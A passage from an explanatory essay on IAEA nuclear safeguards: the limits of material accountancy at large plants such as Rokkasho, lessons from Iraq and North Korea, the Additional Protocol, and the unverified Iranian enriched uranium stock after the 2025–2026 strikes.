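In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a paper, through the Nuclear Control Institute, that asked whether safeguards at bulk-handling facilities were effective. According to Lyman, Miller calculated that with annual inventories, a loss at Rokkasho would have to reach 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 SQs, for inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting it. This is the calculation above with a slightly lower throughput.

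The formula was the IAEA's own, and it underlay the "accountancy verification goal", the weaker detection goal that the agency had adopted for such plants. Lyman notes that this goal was missing from the inspection criteria of 1991 and the glossary of 2001. Some people saw its removal as a return to stricter standards, and Lyman suspected that it concealed an embarrassing figure, but the removal did not improve the measurements.

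Lyman returned to Miller's argument 15 years later and found little progress, citing an expected uncertainty for reprocessing that was still 1%. The 2022 glossary gives the same value, but an unchanged planning figure is weak evidence that instruments haven't improved. In 2006, Shirley Johnson, who had led the IAEA's safeguards project at Rokkasho, discussed an overall uncertainty of 0.7 to 0.8%. That would reduce the 263 kg in the worked example to between 184 and 211 kg, still more than 20 SQs.

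The IAEA doesn't claim that the account alone can detect the loss of one SQ at such a plant. Kuperman and colleagues quote Johnson's 2009 estimate of 80 kg for Rokkasho and her conclusion that the agency therefore needs "added assurance by additional measures". Inspectors check the plant's design for hidden pipes, place seals on tanks of plutonium solution, and use cameras to watch spent fuel on its way into the process. To remove plutonium undetected, a state would have to get it past all of these measures and keep the loss within measurement error.

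This is a good answer to anyone who takes 6% as the overall chance of being caught, but it also shows how little the account adds. Suppose the other measures would detect a removal 90% of the time, independently of the account. Adding the account raises the chance to 90.6%. The 90% is invented. A realistic figure would be much harder to calculate than sigma-MUF, because it depends on which route a state would choose and whether inspectors had thought of it.

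If a camera fails or someone breaks a seal, inspectors can learn much less by measuring the material again at a large plant than at a store of sealed cans, because measurement error in the new balance could still conceal the loss of many SQs. The additional measures at large plants therefore have to work without long interruptions.

Kuperman and colleagues add that seals and cameras can't cover the many pipes, valves and pumps inside a reprocessing plant. They also object that the IAEA shares its laboratory at Rokkasho with the operator, which could allow tampering. The team that designed the Rokkasho system called full cooperation between the IAEA, the state and the operator the most important reason for its success. Safeguards exist in case a state stops cooperating, so a system that depends on cooperation offers less protection than its technology suggests.

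Miller's arithmetic is sound, and the IAEA's former project leader reached much the same result. The remaining dispute is whether surveillance and design checks can make up for the limits of material accountancy. Lyman thinks nobody should run such plants without highly credible assurance that inspectors would detect every significant diversion in time. No measurement system is close to providing that assurance, so his standard is in effect a case against large-scale reprocessing. Governments that want to keep that option have to accept a safeguards conclusion that relies mainly on surveillance.

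### Rokkasho today

Rokkasho, the plant at the centre of this argument, has still not started commercial operation. Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited began building it in 1993 and planned to finish in 1997. Tests with real spent fuel from 2006 to 2008 revealed problems in turning the liquid waste into glass, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's never ending reprocessing saga* (2023). Japan introduced stricter safety rules after the Fukushima accident of 2011.

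In August 2024 the company postponed completion for the 27th time, to the end of March 2027. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (2024) attributes much of the delay to a review of how the ground under the plant would behave in an earthquake. In May 2026 the governor of Aomori prefecture, where the plant stands, said completion "will definitely be delayed" again, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). The national government said the deadline had not changed. In September a Japan Times article, reposted as nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026), still described the policy of reprocessing spent fuel as lacking a clear path forward.

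The plant would not reach full production immediately after completion. Under the company's January 2026 plan, it would separate its first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium between October 2027 and March 2028, and 3.2 tonnes in the year beginning April 2030 (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho*, 2026). Japan's power companies expect it to separate 6.6 tonnes a year when it reprocesses 800 tonnes of spent fuel annually, its full design capacity (Takubo and von Hippel, *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again*, 2023). This is less than the 8 tonnes in the worked example, which assumes that spent fuel contains 1% plutonium.

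With an uncertainty of 1%, the account would become less sensitive at each stage.

| Stage | Plutonium separated | Sigma-MUF | Loss needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First six months of operation | 0.6 tonnes | 6 kg | 20 kg |
| Year beginning April 2030 | 3.2 tonnes | 32 kg | 105 kg |
| Full design capacity, per year | 6.6 tonnes | 66 kg | 217 kg |

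## What a facility's account cannot show

Even with perfect instruments, a plant's account would not show uranium that the state never reported, or a second plant elsewhere in the country. Safeguards specialists therefore distinguish between a correct declaration and a complete one. A declaration is correct if inspectors can account for everything on it, and complete if the state has no other nuclear material or activities that it should have declared.

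In *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, a 2010 history for the US Department of Energy, Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues note that INFCIRC/153 always required safeguards on both declared and undeclared material, since it covers all of a state's nuclear material. But its detailed procedures deal mostly with declared material, and until 1991 inspectors also focused mostly on that. Officials may have tacitly relied on intelligence services to discover any secret programme and tell the IAEA where it was.

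### Iraq, 1991

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave IAEA inspectors far wider rights in Iraq than Iraq's safeguards agreement had. They found that Iraq had been trying for years to enrich uranium and design a bomb. One of its enrichment methods was electromagnetic separation, in which magnets bend a beam of charged uranium atoms and the lighter uranium-235 follows a slightly tighter curve.

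Much of the laboratory work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that inspectors were already visiting. Iraq had declared three facilities there, two research reactors and a fuel fabrication laboratory, and routine inspections covered only agreed points inside them. In other buildings there, Iraq enriched uranium and separated plutonium from uranium it had secretly irradiated. It built its larger plants at undeclared sites elsewhere.

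Iraq properly declared the uranium ore concentrate it had imported from Niger and Portugal, and did not misuse it. It also produced more than 100 tonnes of concentrate at Al Qaim and fed it to an undeclared conversion plant. The IAEA received no reports on the Al Qaim material, which was not yet pure enough for the normal procedures to apply.

If 70% of that concentrate was uranium, Iraq had about seven SQs of natural uranium outside any account. That uranium would have contained roughly 500 kg of uranium-235, so an enrichment process that recovered half of the uranium-235 could have supplied ten SQs of high-enriched uranium. Larger samples and better detectors at the three declared facilities would not have revealed any of the unaccounted uranium.

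Iraq did not even have to report some parts of its programme. Its agreement required it to submit design information on a new plant no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Large plants at Ash Sharqat and Al Furat were well advanced when the war began but had not reached that deadline. INFCIRC/153 also did not require states to report making separator magnets or centrifuge rotors, since these contain no uranium. Rosenthal and colleagues think such specialised work would have pointed to a secret programme if the IAEA had known of it.

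### North Korea, 1992

By the time North Korea's safeguards agreement entered into force in April 1992, the country had already operated a reactor and a reprocessing plant at Yongbyon without inspection. It declared that it had separated less than 100 g of plutonium, about one-eightieth of an SQ, in one campaign from a few dozen damaged fuel elements. An account that opened with this amount could have balanced every year afterwards even if the country had hidden more plutonium.

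Inspectors sampled the plutonium and wiped surfaces in the gloveboxes where staff had handled it. Rosenthal and colleagues report that laboratory analysis indicated several reprocessing campaigns rather than one.

Chemists can date a reprocessing campaign by measuring the americium in the plutonium. Reprocessing removes americium, but plutonium-241 then decays into new americium-241 at a known rate. One year after separation, a sample contains about 5 atoms of americium-241 for every 100 of plutonium-241, and after three years about 16. Samples from a single campaign should all give the same date, so different dates suggest that the operator ran the plant more than once.

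The samples contradicted the declared history but could not show how much plutonium was undeclared. The United States suspected that North Korea had removed up to a full core of fuel in 1989 and reprocessed it. A reactor of this type makes a little under 1 g of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat, so 300 days at 20 to 25 megawatts, roughly the Yongbyon reactor's full power, would make 5 to 7 kg. The true total could have been from under 100 g to nearly one SQ or more.

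Reprocessing waste could have narrowed that range. US satellite images showed what appeared to be two disguised waste sites near the plant. North Korea refused access, saying they were military facilities. The IAEA then demanded a special inspection, which INFCIRC/153 allows when routine information is inadequate. The only previous one was in Romania, at the government's own request. North Korea refused again and threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA's Board reported it to the Security Council.

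The inspectors did much better than in Iraq, partly because the suspicious activity took place at or beside declared facilities, where they could take samples. They found that the declaration was incomplete but could not correct it without access to the waste.

### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA began by using its existing powers more fully. From 1992 it asked states for design information much earlier, starting when they decided to build a plant. In 1993 it launched Programme 93+2, a review of safeguards that it planned to finish in two years. Staff tested new measures in field trials and separated those the IAEA could already use from those that needed new legal authority.

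In 1995 the Board accepted the measures that needed no new authority, including environmental sampling wherever inspectors already had access. The others went into the Model Additional Protocol, which member states negotiated between July 1996 and April 1997. States can choose whether to adopt it, and by June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had brought a protocol into force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

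The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1997) requires a state to describe every building on its nuclear sites, the location and capacity of its uranium mines, and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. The state must also report each location that holds more than ten tonnes (one SQ) of uranium not yet pure enough for the normal procedures. Iraq's undeclared concentrate would have far exceeded that threshold. The protocol does not require detailed accountancy for this material, so inspectors can compare the reported quantity with other evidence but have no detailed accounts to audit.

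Two annexes cover equipment. Annex I lists 15 activities, such as making centrifuge rotors or building heavily shielded cells for handling irradiated material. The state must report where these activities take place and on what scale. Annex II lists equipment and materials whose export the state must report every quarter. *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (2022), from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, explains that Annex I targets chokepoints in the nuclear fuel cycle.

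Export reports let the IAEA compare one government's declaration with what another government says it exported there. An importing state has to confirm a delivery only if the IAEA asks, although the agency had once proposed that both exporter and importer report. Neither annex includes equipment for making the weapon itself or dual-use goods, which also have ordinary industrial uses.

The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access" to places outside the routine inspections.

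| Place | When inspectors may go | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on a declared nuclear site | Selectively, to check that nothing is undeclared | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, apply seals |
| Mines and places with early-stage or exempted material | Selectively, to check that nothing is undeclared | Look around, count and sample material, take environmental samples, examine records |
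| Declared research and manufacturing sites elsewhere | To resolve a question or inconsistency | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, examine production and shipping records |
| Any other location in the state | To resolve a question or inconsistency | Take environmental samples, then look around and measure radiation if the samples leave the question open |

The IAEA must normally give 24 hours' notice of access, or two hours when inspectors are already visiting the site. The state may restrict what inspectors see in order to protect commercial secrets or information useful for making weapons. If it cannot provide access to a place outside its nuclear sites, it must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the IAEA in another way. The protocol also bars the IAEA from checking declarations "mechanistically or systematically".

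In Iraq, these rights would have let inspectors enter the undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. They would have helped less at Tarmiya, an undeclared enrichment plant far from any declared site. At least one government suspected Tarmiya before the war, but the IAEA would have had no reason to ask for access until it received that information or found its own.

### Particles, images and trade records

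An inspector takes an environmental sample by wiping a surface with a clean cloth, then sends the cloth to a laboratory. Processing nuclear material releases fine dust that is hard to remove completely. A mass spectrometer can measure the isotopes in a particle of uranium dioxide one micrometre across, which weighs about six trillionths of a gram.

Measuring particles individually matters because an average can hide a few unusual ones. Suppose a cloth from an enrichment plant picks up 1,000 particles of uranium at 4% enrichment and one particle of the same size at 90%. The average enrichment is just under 4.1%, which would look normal at a plant that makes reactor fuel, even though a particle at 90% would not.

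The IAEA first used this technique in Iraq, where it proved good at detecting undeclared activities near the sampled location. It has more recently found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations in Iran. Inspectors cannot tell from a particle how many kilograms passed through a building, and the particle may have arrived on second-hand equipment. They can ask the state to explain the finding, but they cannot enter it in the account as a quantity of material.

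Someone must also choose where to sample. The Additional Protocol provides for collecting air, water, soil or vegetation over a wide area, but only after the Board has approved the method and its procedures.

Satellite images can help inspectors choose where to look by showing new construction, buried structures or power lines that a declared purpose does not explain, but they cannot show what happens under a roof. Before the first inspection in postwar Iraq, the IAEA's team received a briefing that Tarmiya might be enriching uranium with centrifuges. The plant did enrich uranium, but it used electromagnetic separation.

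Trade records can reveal a programme before it has any nuclear material. Iraq had bought centrifuge components and specialised high-voltage power supplies abroad. In the year before the war, foreign governments were tracking and intercepting some of its purchases but did not tell the IAEA. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that the evidence might not have been much use because it did not identify any location in Iraq.

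The IAEA had been wary of information from third parties, but after Iraq, Director General Hans Blix insisted that inspectors needed all available information to find undeclared activities. The Board was "stunned to silence" when staff showed it the US images of North Korea. A government may pass on information selectively or get it wrong, so the IAEA has to test it against other evidence.

### From possible routes to a conclusion

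The IAEA organises this evidence through acquisition path analysis, in which staff map the technically plausible ways a particular state could obtain one SQ of weapon-ready material. For a state with power reactors but no enrichment or reprocessing plant, one path would be to remove spent fuel, reprocess it in a hidden plant and turn the plutonium into metal. Another would be to mine uranium secretly and enrich it.

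Staff then estimate how long the state would need to complete each path. These estimates depend on the state's industry, equipment and knowledge, and allow for plants it has yet to build, unlike the conversion times used to set inspection deadlines. Experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped the IAEA define a model undeclared plant, with standard times for processing one SQ, so that different teams would reach comparable estimates.

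The IAEA calls a path near term if it would take two years or less, medium term if it would take between two and five years, and long term if it would take more than five. Shorter paths and those involving sensitive material or processes get higher coverage goals, which guide the detection target for each step.

A path can have good coverage even if some of its steps are hard to detect. Suppose inspectors have a 50% chance of noticing that spent fuel is missing, and analysts have an independent 30% chance of finding the hidden reprocessing plant. Together they would detect the path 65% of the time, since the chance of missing both is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The 50% could come from a sampling plan, but nobody has a comparable way to calculate the 30%.

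If a state has an Additional Protocol and the IAEA finds no diversion and no sign of undeclared material or activities, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. According to the IAEA, Morocco first received this conclusion for 2024.

Two safeguards specialists, Bytchkov and Carlson, write in *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture* that safeguards rest on the hypothesis that a violation will produce physical or informational signs that inspectors should be able to detect. If inspectors find none, the IAEA may conclude that the state is complying. Before 1991 the agency looked for these signs mostly through quantitative checks on accounts. It has since added qualitative analysis of everything it knows about the state.

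A clean result means more when the search was more likely to find a violation. Suppose 2% of states with a similar record had a secret programme, and the IAEA's methods would detect such a programme 60% of the time. A clean result would reduce the chance of a secret programme in that state from 2% to about 0.8%. With a 90% chance of detection, it would fall to 0.2%. These percentages are invented, and the IAEA has no reliable way to measure the real ones, because it cannot know how many secret programmes it has missed.

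A thorough check of completeness can require a government's cooperation as well as evidence from accountancy, as it did in South Africa after the government decided to cooperate. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 after years of uninspected enrichment, and let the IAEA visit any location the agency considered necessary. Inspectors asked about a concealed nuclear test shaft and discrepancies in the material inventory. In 1993 the government disclosed that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons, and it allowed inspectors to interview former staff.

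### Uniform rules or judgement

The IAEA plans inspections country by country under its state-level concept, which it introduced in 2004. It takes six state-specific factors into account:

- the type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion the IAEA has drawn for the state
- the state's nuclear fuel cycle and related technical capabilities
- the technical capabilities of the national or regional authority that keeps the accounts
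- the IAEA's ability to use particular measures there, such as short-notice inspections
- the nature and extent of the state's cooperation
- the IAEA's experience of applying safeguards in the state

A state's fuel cycle capabilities are fairly easy to assess from evidence that the state can check. Its cooperation is more contentious, because a state that questions an inspector's request may be defending its legal rights or hiding something, and IAEA staff have to decide which is more likely.

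Russia and several other states objected to the concept in debates at the IAEA from 2012. They feared that staff would treat politically favoured states more gently, and that the few governments with extensive intelligence services could steer inspections towards their rivals. Uniform criteria give a state some protection, because it can compare its inspections with the rules and with inspections of similar plants in other states.

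Supporters answer that the uniform criteria directed effort to the wrong places, because states with large civil programmes received the most attention even if they gave little cause for concern. Iraq had only three declared facilities at Tuwaitha, and inspectors following the criteria would not have entered the buildings next door.

Larrimore, who helped write the criteria, defends them against the charge that they were too prescriptive and inflexible. He argues that they suited states that were keeping their commitments, but were not enough for states about which there were factual grounds for concern. In the following decade he helped introduce the principle of "differentiation without discrimination", which would allow different inspections in different states, provided that the reasons were the same for all.

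The Director General explained the state-level concept at length in 2013 and 2014, and member states welcomed the clarifications. In 2024 the IAEA completed a procedure whose standard plant model and path categories address the objection more directly by leaving less to individual judgement. By mid-2025 the IAEA had used the procedure for 45 states, and it reported that the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell in almost all of them.

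That result suggests that the change has not led to intrusive inspections or freed large resources for other work. But the 45 states had all received the broader conclusion, so they were the least likely to provoke a dispute. The IAEA is still adapting the procedure for states without that conclusion, where judgements about missing information matter more. The critics' concern about discretion is therefore still reasonable, although returning to uniform facility checks would make undeclared plants even harder to find.

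### Research that states need not declare

A state that develops a new enrichment process may do years of work before it uses any uranium. The IAEA's Model Protocol therefore requires information about some research that involves no nuclear material. The work must be "specifically related to any process or system development aspect" of one of these areas:

- conversion of nuclear material
- enrichment
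- fuel fabrication
- reactors
- critical facilities, which are experimental assemblies for studying chain reactions
- reprocessing
- processing of intermediate or high-level waste that contains plutonium, high-enriched uranium or uranium-233

The definition excludes "theoretical or basic scientific research", as well as work on medical, agricultural and other applications, health and environmental effects, and better maintenance.

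The state must declare relevant research that it funds, authorises or controls, including work abroad. For other research on its territory, it must make every reasonable effort to provide information, but only if the work concerns enrichment, reprocessing or the listed waste processing. A company's independent research on a new reactor could therefore fall outside the requirement if it used no nuclear material.

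In laser enrichment, basic research can be hard to separate from process development. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 absorb slightly different wavelengths, so lasers can excite uranium-235 without exciting uranium-238. Calculating those wavelengths is basic science, but using them to design a separation system is process development, which the state may have to declare. The calculations could be identical in both cases, so the only difference may be what the researchers intend to do next.

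Because of the exclusion, states need not declare early theoretical work to the IAEA, even if it later makes enrichment much easier. They also need not declare physics calculations for a bomb, because designing a weapon is not one of the listed fuel-cycle steps. Inspectors may learn about such work from publications or intelligence, but omitting it would not make a state's declaration under the protocol incomplete.

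If states had to declare all basic research, they would have to describe large parts of ordinary physics and chemistry. It is also much harder to define what to verify in research than in a stock of uranium. Leaving research undeclared is tolerable for nuclear weapons because a theory does not produce fissile material. A state still has to build equipment and process uranium or plutonium, which gives inspectors something to detect. If researchers found an enrichment method that needed only a small workshop and common equipment, a state could get from an undeclared theory to a usable stock with much less work, and the IAEA would have less time to detect the work.

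## What happens when inspectors lose access: Iran since June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and IAEA inspectors have not been able to check the material since. If all the uranium was enriched to 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities.

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, has said that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs, but that this does not mean Iran has one, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. The uranium would need little further enrichment to reach the 90% usually called weapons-grade. For every nine atoms of uranium-235, natural uranium has more than 1,200 atoms of uranium-238, Iran's 60% uranium has six, and 90% uranium has one. Iran's centrifuges have therefore already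 removed nearly all the uranium-238 they would need to remove to reach 90%.

The estimate appears in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a report to the Board of Governors dated 12 November. It also covers Iran's other uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process. The last two columns below assume that each batch was at the top of its range.

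| Enrichment | Uranium (kg) | Uranium-235 (kg) | SQs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 | 48 | 0.6 |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 | 301 | 4.0 |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 | 37 | 0.5 if just below 20%, 1.5 if at 20% |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 | 265 | 10.6 |

Iran had another 834.4 kg of enriched uranium in other forms.

The figure for the 60% material is well founded. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it, and the IAEA estimated the other 8 kg from information Iran provided and the plants' past operating records. Those 8 kg contain less than 5 kg of uranium-235, which is less than a fifth of an SQ. The serious uncertainty is what happened to the stock after 13 June.

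### An overdue inspection

On 30 July 2025 the IAEA wrote to Iran that verification of its high-enriched uranium was overdue. The timeliness goal for this material is one month, and inspectors had stopped work 47 days earlier. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that they had carried out inspections in Iran almost daily before the attacks. By mid-November 2026 they had not checked the high-enriched uranium for 17 months, and the one-year goal for low-enriched uranium had also passed.

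The IAEA has also lost continuity of knowledge of the declared material at the bombed facilities. Inspectors' earlier measurements are still good evidence of what each container held in June 2025, but they can't show where the container is now or whether anyone has opened it.

Iran may have moved some containers of uranium hexafluoride. Those could be intact, but inspectors would have to find them and measure them again. Others may lie behind a blocked tunnel entrance, undamaged but out of reach. Bombs may have broken some open. Uranium hexafluoride is solid at room temperature, but it reacts with moisture to form a toxic gas and a uranium compound that dissolves in water. Uranium from a broken container could therefore scatter through the rubble or wash into the soil.

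The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* judges that Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% probably survived the strikes of June 2025. Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20% and 60% in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), the agency told Iran in February 2026 that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance, and asked to verify the material inside. The images can't show what the vehicles were carrying, and Iran did not let inspectors in, replying that the tunnels had come under attack.

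### From non-compliance to the Security Council

The dispute began before the bombing, over traces of uranium that inspectors had found at several undeclared sites. Since 2019 Iran has failed to give "technically credible answers" about the material's origin and present location, according to Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*. Western officials suspect that the traces are further evidence of a secret weapons programme that lasted until 2003. Iran says its programme is entirely peaceful.

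In May 2025 Grossi reported that Iran had not declared nuclear material and activities at undeclared locations, and that undeclared material might still be in the country. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The finding did not depend on the 60% stock, which Iran had declared, so accounting for all of that stock would not resolve the questions about the older, undeclared material.

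Israel attacked Iran from 13 to 24 June, and the United States struck three nuclear facilities on 22 June. By the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

Inspectors returned in late August, but only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which the June strikes had not affected. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared facilities and material. Iran agreed to report on the bombed facilities and their material "at the earliest possible time".

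Over the next two months Iran opened several undamaged facilities to inspectors but none of the bombed ones. Meanwhile, European governments used the snapback mechanism to restore earlier UN sanctions, a step that Iran, Russia and China consider legally invalid. On 20 November the Board asked Grossi for regular reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day. It still allowed some visits, and by mid-February 2026 inspectors had been to every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant in early construction that held no nuclear material.

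The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA stopped its inspections a second time. Since then inspectors have returned only to Bushehr.

A settlement briefly looked possible in the summer. On 17 June President Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum that envisaged diluting the enriched uranium inside Iran under IAEA supervision, according to the text of a later IAEA report published by Tabnak, an Iranian news site. Grossi insisted that inspections would take place (Euronews, *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'*, 2026). Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July.

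On 9 September 2026 the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’* describes new punitive measures as unlikely, because Russia and China voted against the referral and can veto such measures.

In his report of 13 November 2026, Grossi wrote that the IAEA was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. When the Board met on 18 November, he told reporters that the agency could not say where the material was or what had happened to it, according to ABC Color's *El OIEA pide a Irán cooperación* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded the inspectors' immediate return.

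Iran's position has since hardened. On 29 November Mohammad Eslami, head of its atomic energy organisation, said the IAEA could not demand inspections of attacked sites while it was unwilling to condemn the attacks, according to Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*. Members of parliament have registered bills to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Russian magazine Profil reported. A group of Iranian academics has drafted another that would make withdrawal automatic if anyone attacked the country's nuclear sites, according to ABNA, an Iranian news agency. Withdrawal would end Iran's comprehensive safeguards agreement, and with it the legal basis for most of the inspections in dispute.

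### The Isfahan enrichment plant

On 12 June 2025, the day of the Board's non-compliance finding, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency asked for immediate access and Iran agreed, but the bombing began the next day. The agency cancelled the visit, and inspectors have never seen the plant.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (4 June 2026) confirms that the agency still did not know the plant's precise location, whether it worked, or whether it had ever held nuclear material. Iran said in February 2026 that the plant had been subjected to military attacks. The IAEA could not check this, and offered to begin by examining the design information in Tehran instead of at the site.

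Iran could announce the plant so late because in February 2021 it stopped applying the rule that states must report a new facility as soon as they decide to build it. The older 180-day rule had let Iraq leave two large plants unreported before 1991. The IAEA maintains that Iran cannot drop the newer rule on its own.

A working enrichment plant could raise the 60% stock to 90%, or make more 60% material from the low-enriched uranium. Iranian officials say the country has stopped enriching uranium because its plants at Natanz and Fordow were damaged, but the IAEA can't confirm that. The agency also hasn't had access to the workshops where Iran makes and assembles centrifuges since February 2021, so it doesn't know how many centrifuges Iran has.

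### Missing, unverified or diverted

Grossi's statement that the IAEA cannot rule out diversion is easy to misread as an accusation.

Material is missing if an inventory finds less than the books show. Nobody outside Iran has been able to take an inventory at the bombed facilities, so the IAEA has no closing figure from which to calculate MUF, and the stock counts as unverified rather than missing. The IAEA has not claimed that Iran diverted the stock, which would mean removing it from peaceful use. Tabnak, introducing its text of the November report, rightly noted that the agency's inability to verify the material does not prove that anyone diverted it to weapons.

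The distinction gives Iran limited legal protection, because the Board can report a state if the IAEA cannot rule out diversion, even without proof of it.

Refusing access is also weak evidence of what happened. Iran would have reason to keep inspectors out if it were building a weapon, but also if it feared that their findings would guide the next air strike. Still, the long gap makes the unverified stock more worrying, because the IAEA estimates that turning an unirradiated uranium compound into weapon parts takes one to three weeks if the necessary plants are ready. A new inspection could still discover a diversion from 2025, but it might come far too late to warn other governments.

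### Iran's case and the IAEA's answer

Iran argues that military operations and threats make it impossible to carry out its safeguards obligations, not that its safeguards agreement has ended. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, made this argument in September 2026, saying that Iran had "neither stopped nor suspended its safeguards obligations". In a February 2026 letter, Iran had called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" under these conditions and inconsistent with its essential security.

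The claim that inspections are impossible is hard to reconcile with Iran's own decisions. Its law of July 2025 suspended cooperation, and in November 2025 it told the IAEA that any cooperation depended on its Supreme National Security Council. Inspectors also worked at Bushehr in June 2026, although Iran had reported attacks on the site in March and April and satellite images showed damage about 350 metres from the reactor. Physical danger alone therefore does not explain why Iran has kept inspectors out of the Tehran research reactor, which they had visited the previous autumn.

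Iran's argument about information is stronger. The Board has asked Grossi to report the locations of the uranium as well as its quantity, chemical form and enrichment. The United States sits on the Board and has bombed Iranian nuclear sites, so an accurate declaration could give it a list of targets. Araghchi also pointed out that the Board's June 2025 resolution came less than 24 hours before the first attacks, according to Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*.

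Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi said the IAEA probably wanted to visit damaged facilities to assess how well American weapons had worked, the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Iran also said a US offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear work could encourage inspectors to spy.

Grossi answers that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, or make the cooperation required by the agreement conditional on the removal of threats. He has offered to adapt procedures to Iran's safety and security concerns, and told Iran that inspectors would try to protect confidential information. On the first day of the bombing, he told the Board that nuclear facilities must never be attacked. He also cited IAEA resolutions that treat armed attacks on peaceful facilities as violations of the UN Charter. Iran wants the agency to condemn the US and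 Israeli strikes explicitly.

The IAEA has the better legal argument, but its assurances don't remove the risk that declaring the stock would expose it to attack. Safeguards work more easily when a state can declare where its material is without fearing an attack.

Iran has weakened its case by widening its conditions. Grossi said in November that the Cairo agreement had dealt with site safety and contamination, but that Iran now wanted a broader political settlement before inspectors returned. Gharibabadi has ruled out access until Iran's conditions are met and the war ends permanently. Iran's terms for ending the war include lifting sanctions and releasing frozen assets, neither of which would make an inspection safer.

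### Rebuilding the inventory

Iran would first have to submit a special report, which its agreement requires after events such as attacks or earthquakes. The report would have to give the location and status of the nuclear material and the condition of the damaged facilities. Iran would also have to provide updated design information for each facility.

Inspectors would then agree with Iran on safe ways to enter the sites. They would look for the containers, compare them with the pre-war records, weigh them and analyse samples. They would also need to estimate how much uranium remained in broken centrifuges and pipes, and check any new storage sites. Once they had a reliable figure, they could use new seals and cameras to keep it valid.

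Even if inspectors found 440.9 kg of uranium at 60%, Iran could still have diverted some material. Suppose it had diverted one SQ, about 42 kg of this uranium, and replaced it by enriching some of its 5% stock. This would take about 615 kg of the 5% material if the leftover uranium was at 1%. The 60% uranium would again total 440.9 kg, so inspectors have to balance uranium and uranium-235 across the whole stock, including the leftovers from enrichment.

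War damage could make a loss harder to detect. The IAEA's reports up to June 2026 do not estimate how much material the attacks destroyed or scattered, so any calculation has to assume what share was affected. The IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of 0.2% at enrichment plants, which would be about half a kilogram for 265 kg of uranium-235 in intact containers. For waste it expects 25%, and rubble may well be harder to measure.

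The table below applies the 25% figure to the damaged part of the 60% stock. It assumes that inspectors can reach all the debris, and uses a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Share of the stock in broken containers | Standard deviation of the measurement | Loss needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 kg of uranium-235 | 22 kg (0.9 SQ) |
| 25% | 17 kg | 54 kg (2.2 SQs) |
| 50% | 33 kg | 109 kg (4.4 SQs) |
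| 100% | 66 kg | 218 kg (8.7 SQs) |

If a tenth of the stock was in broken containers, inspectors would have a good chance of detecting the loss of one SQ. If half was, Iran could blame a shortfall of several SQs on the bombing, and inspectors might not be able to disprove that from measurements alone.

Inspectors could test such a claim with other evidence. Bombs can scatter uranium but don't destroy it, so a burst container should leave metal fragments and particles of uranium enriched to about 60%. If Iran said that ten containers had broken in a particular room, inspectors could look for the remains of ten containers there. Finding them would support Iran's account but would not prove that the containers were full when the bombs fell.

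Uranium in a collapsed tunnel would be harder to account for. If Iran declared it irrecoverable and nobody could safely dig it out, inspectors would have no debris to measure or sample. The IAEA could watch the site for signs of excavation, but it would have to rely on Iran's declaration of how much uranium was inside.

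## Why counting works less well for chemicals and fails for pathogens

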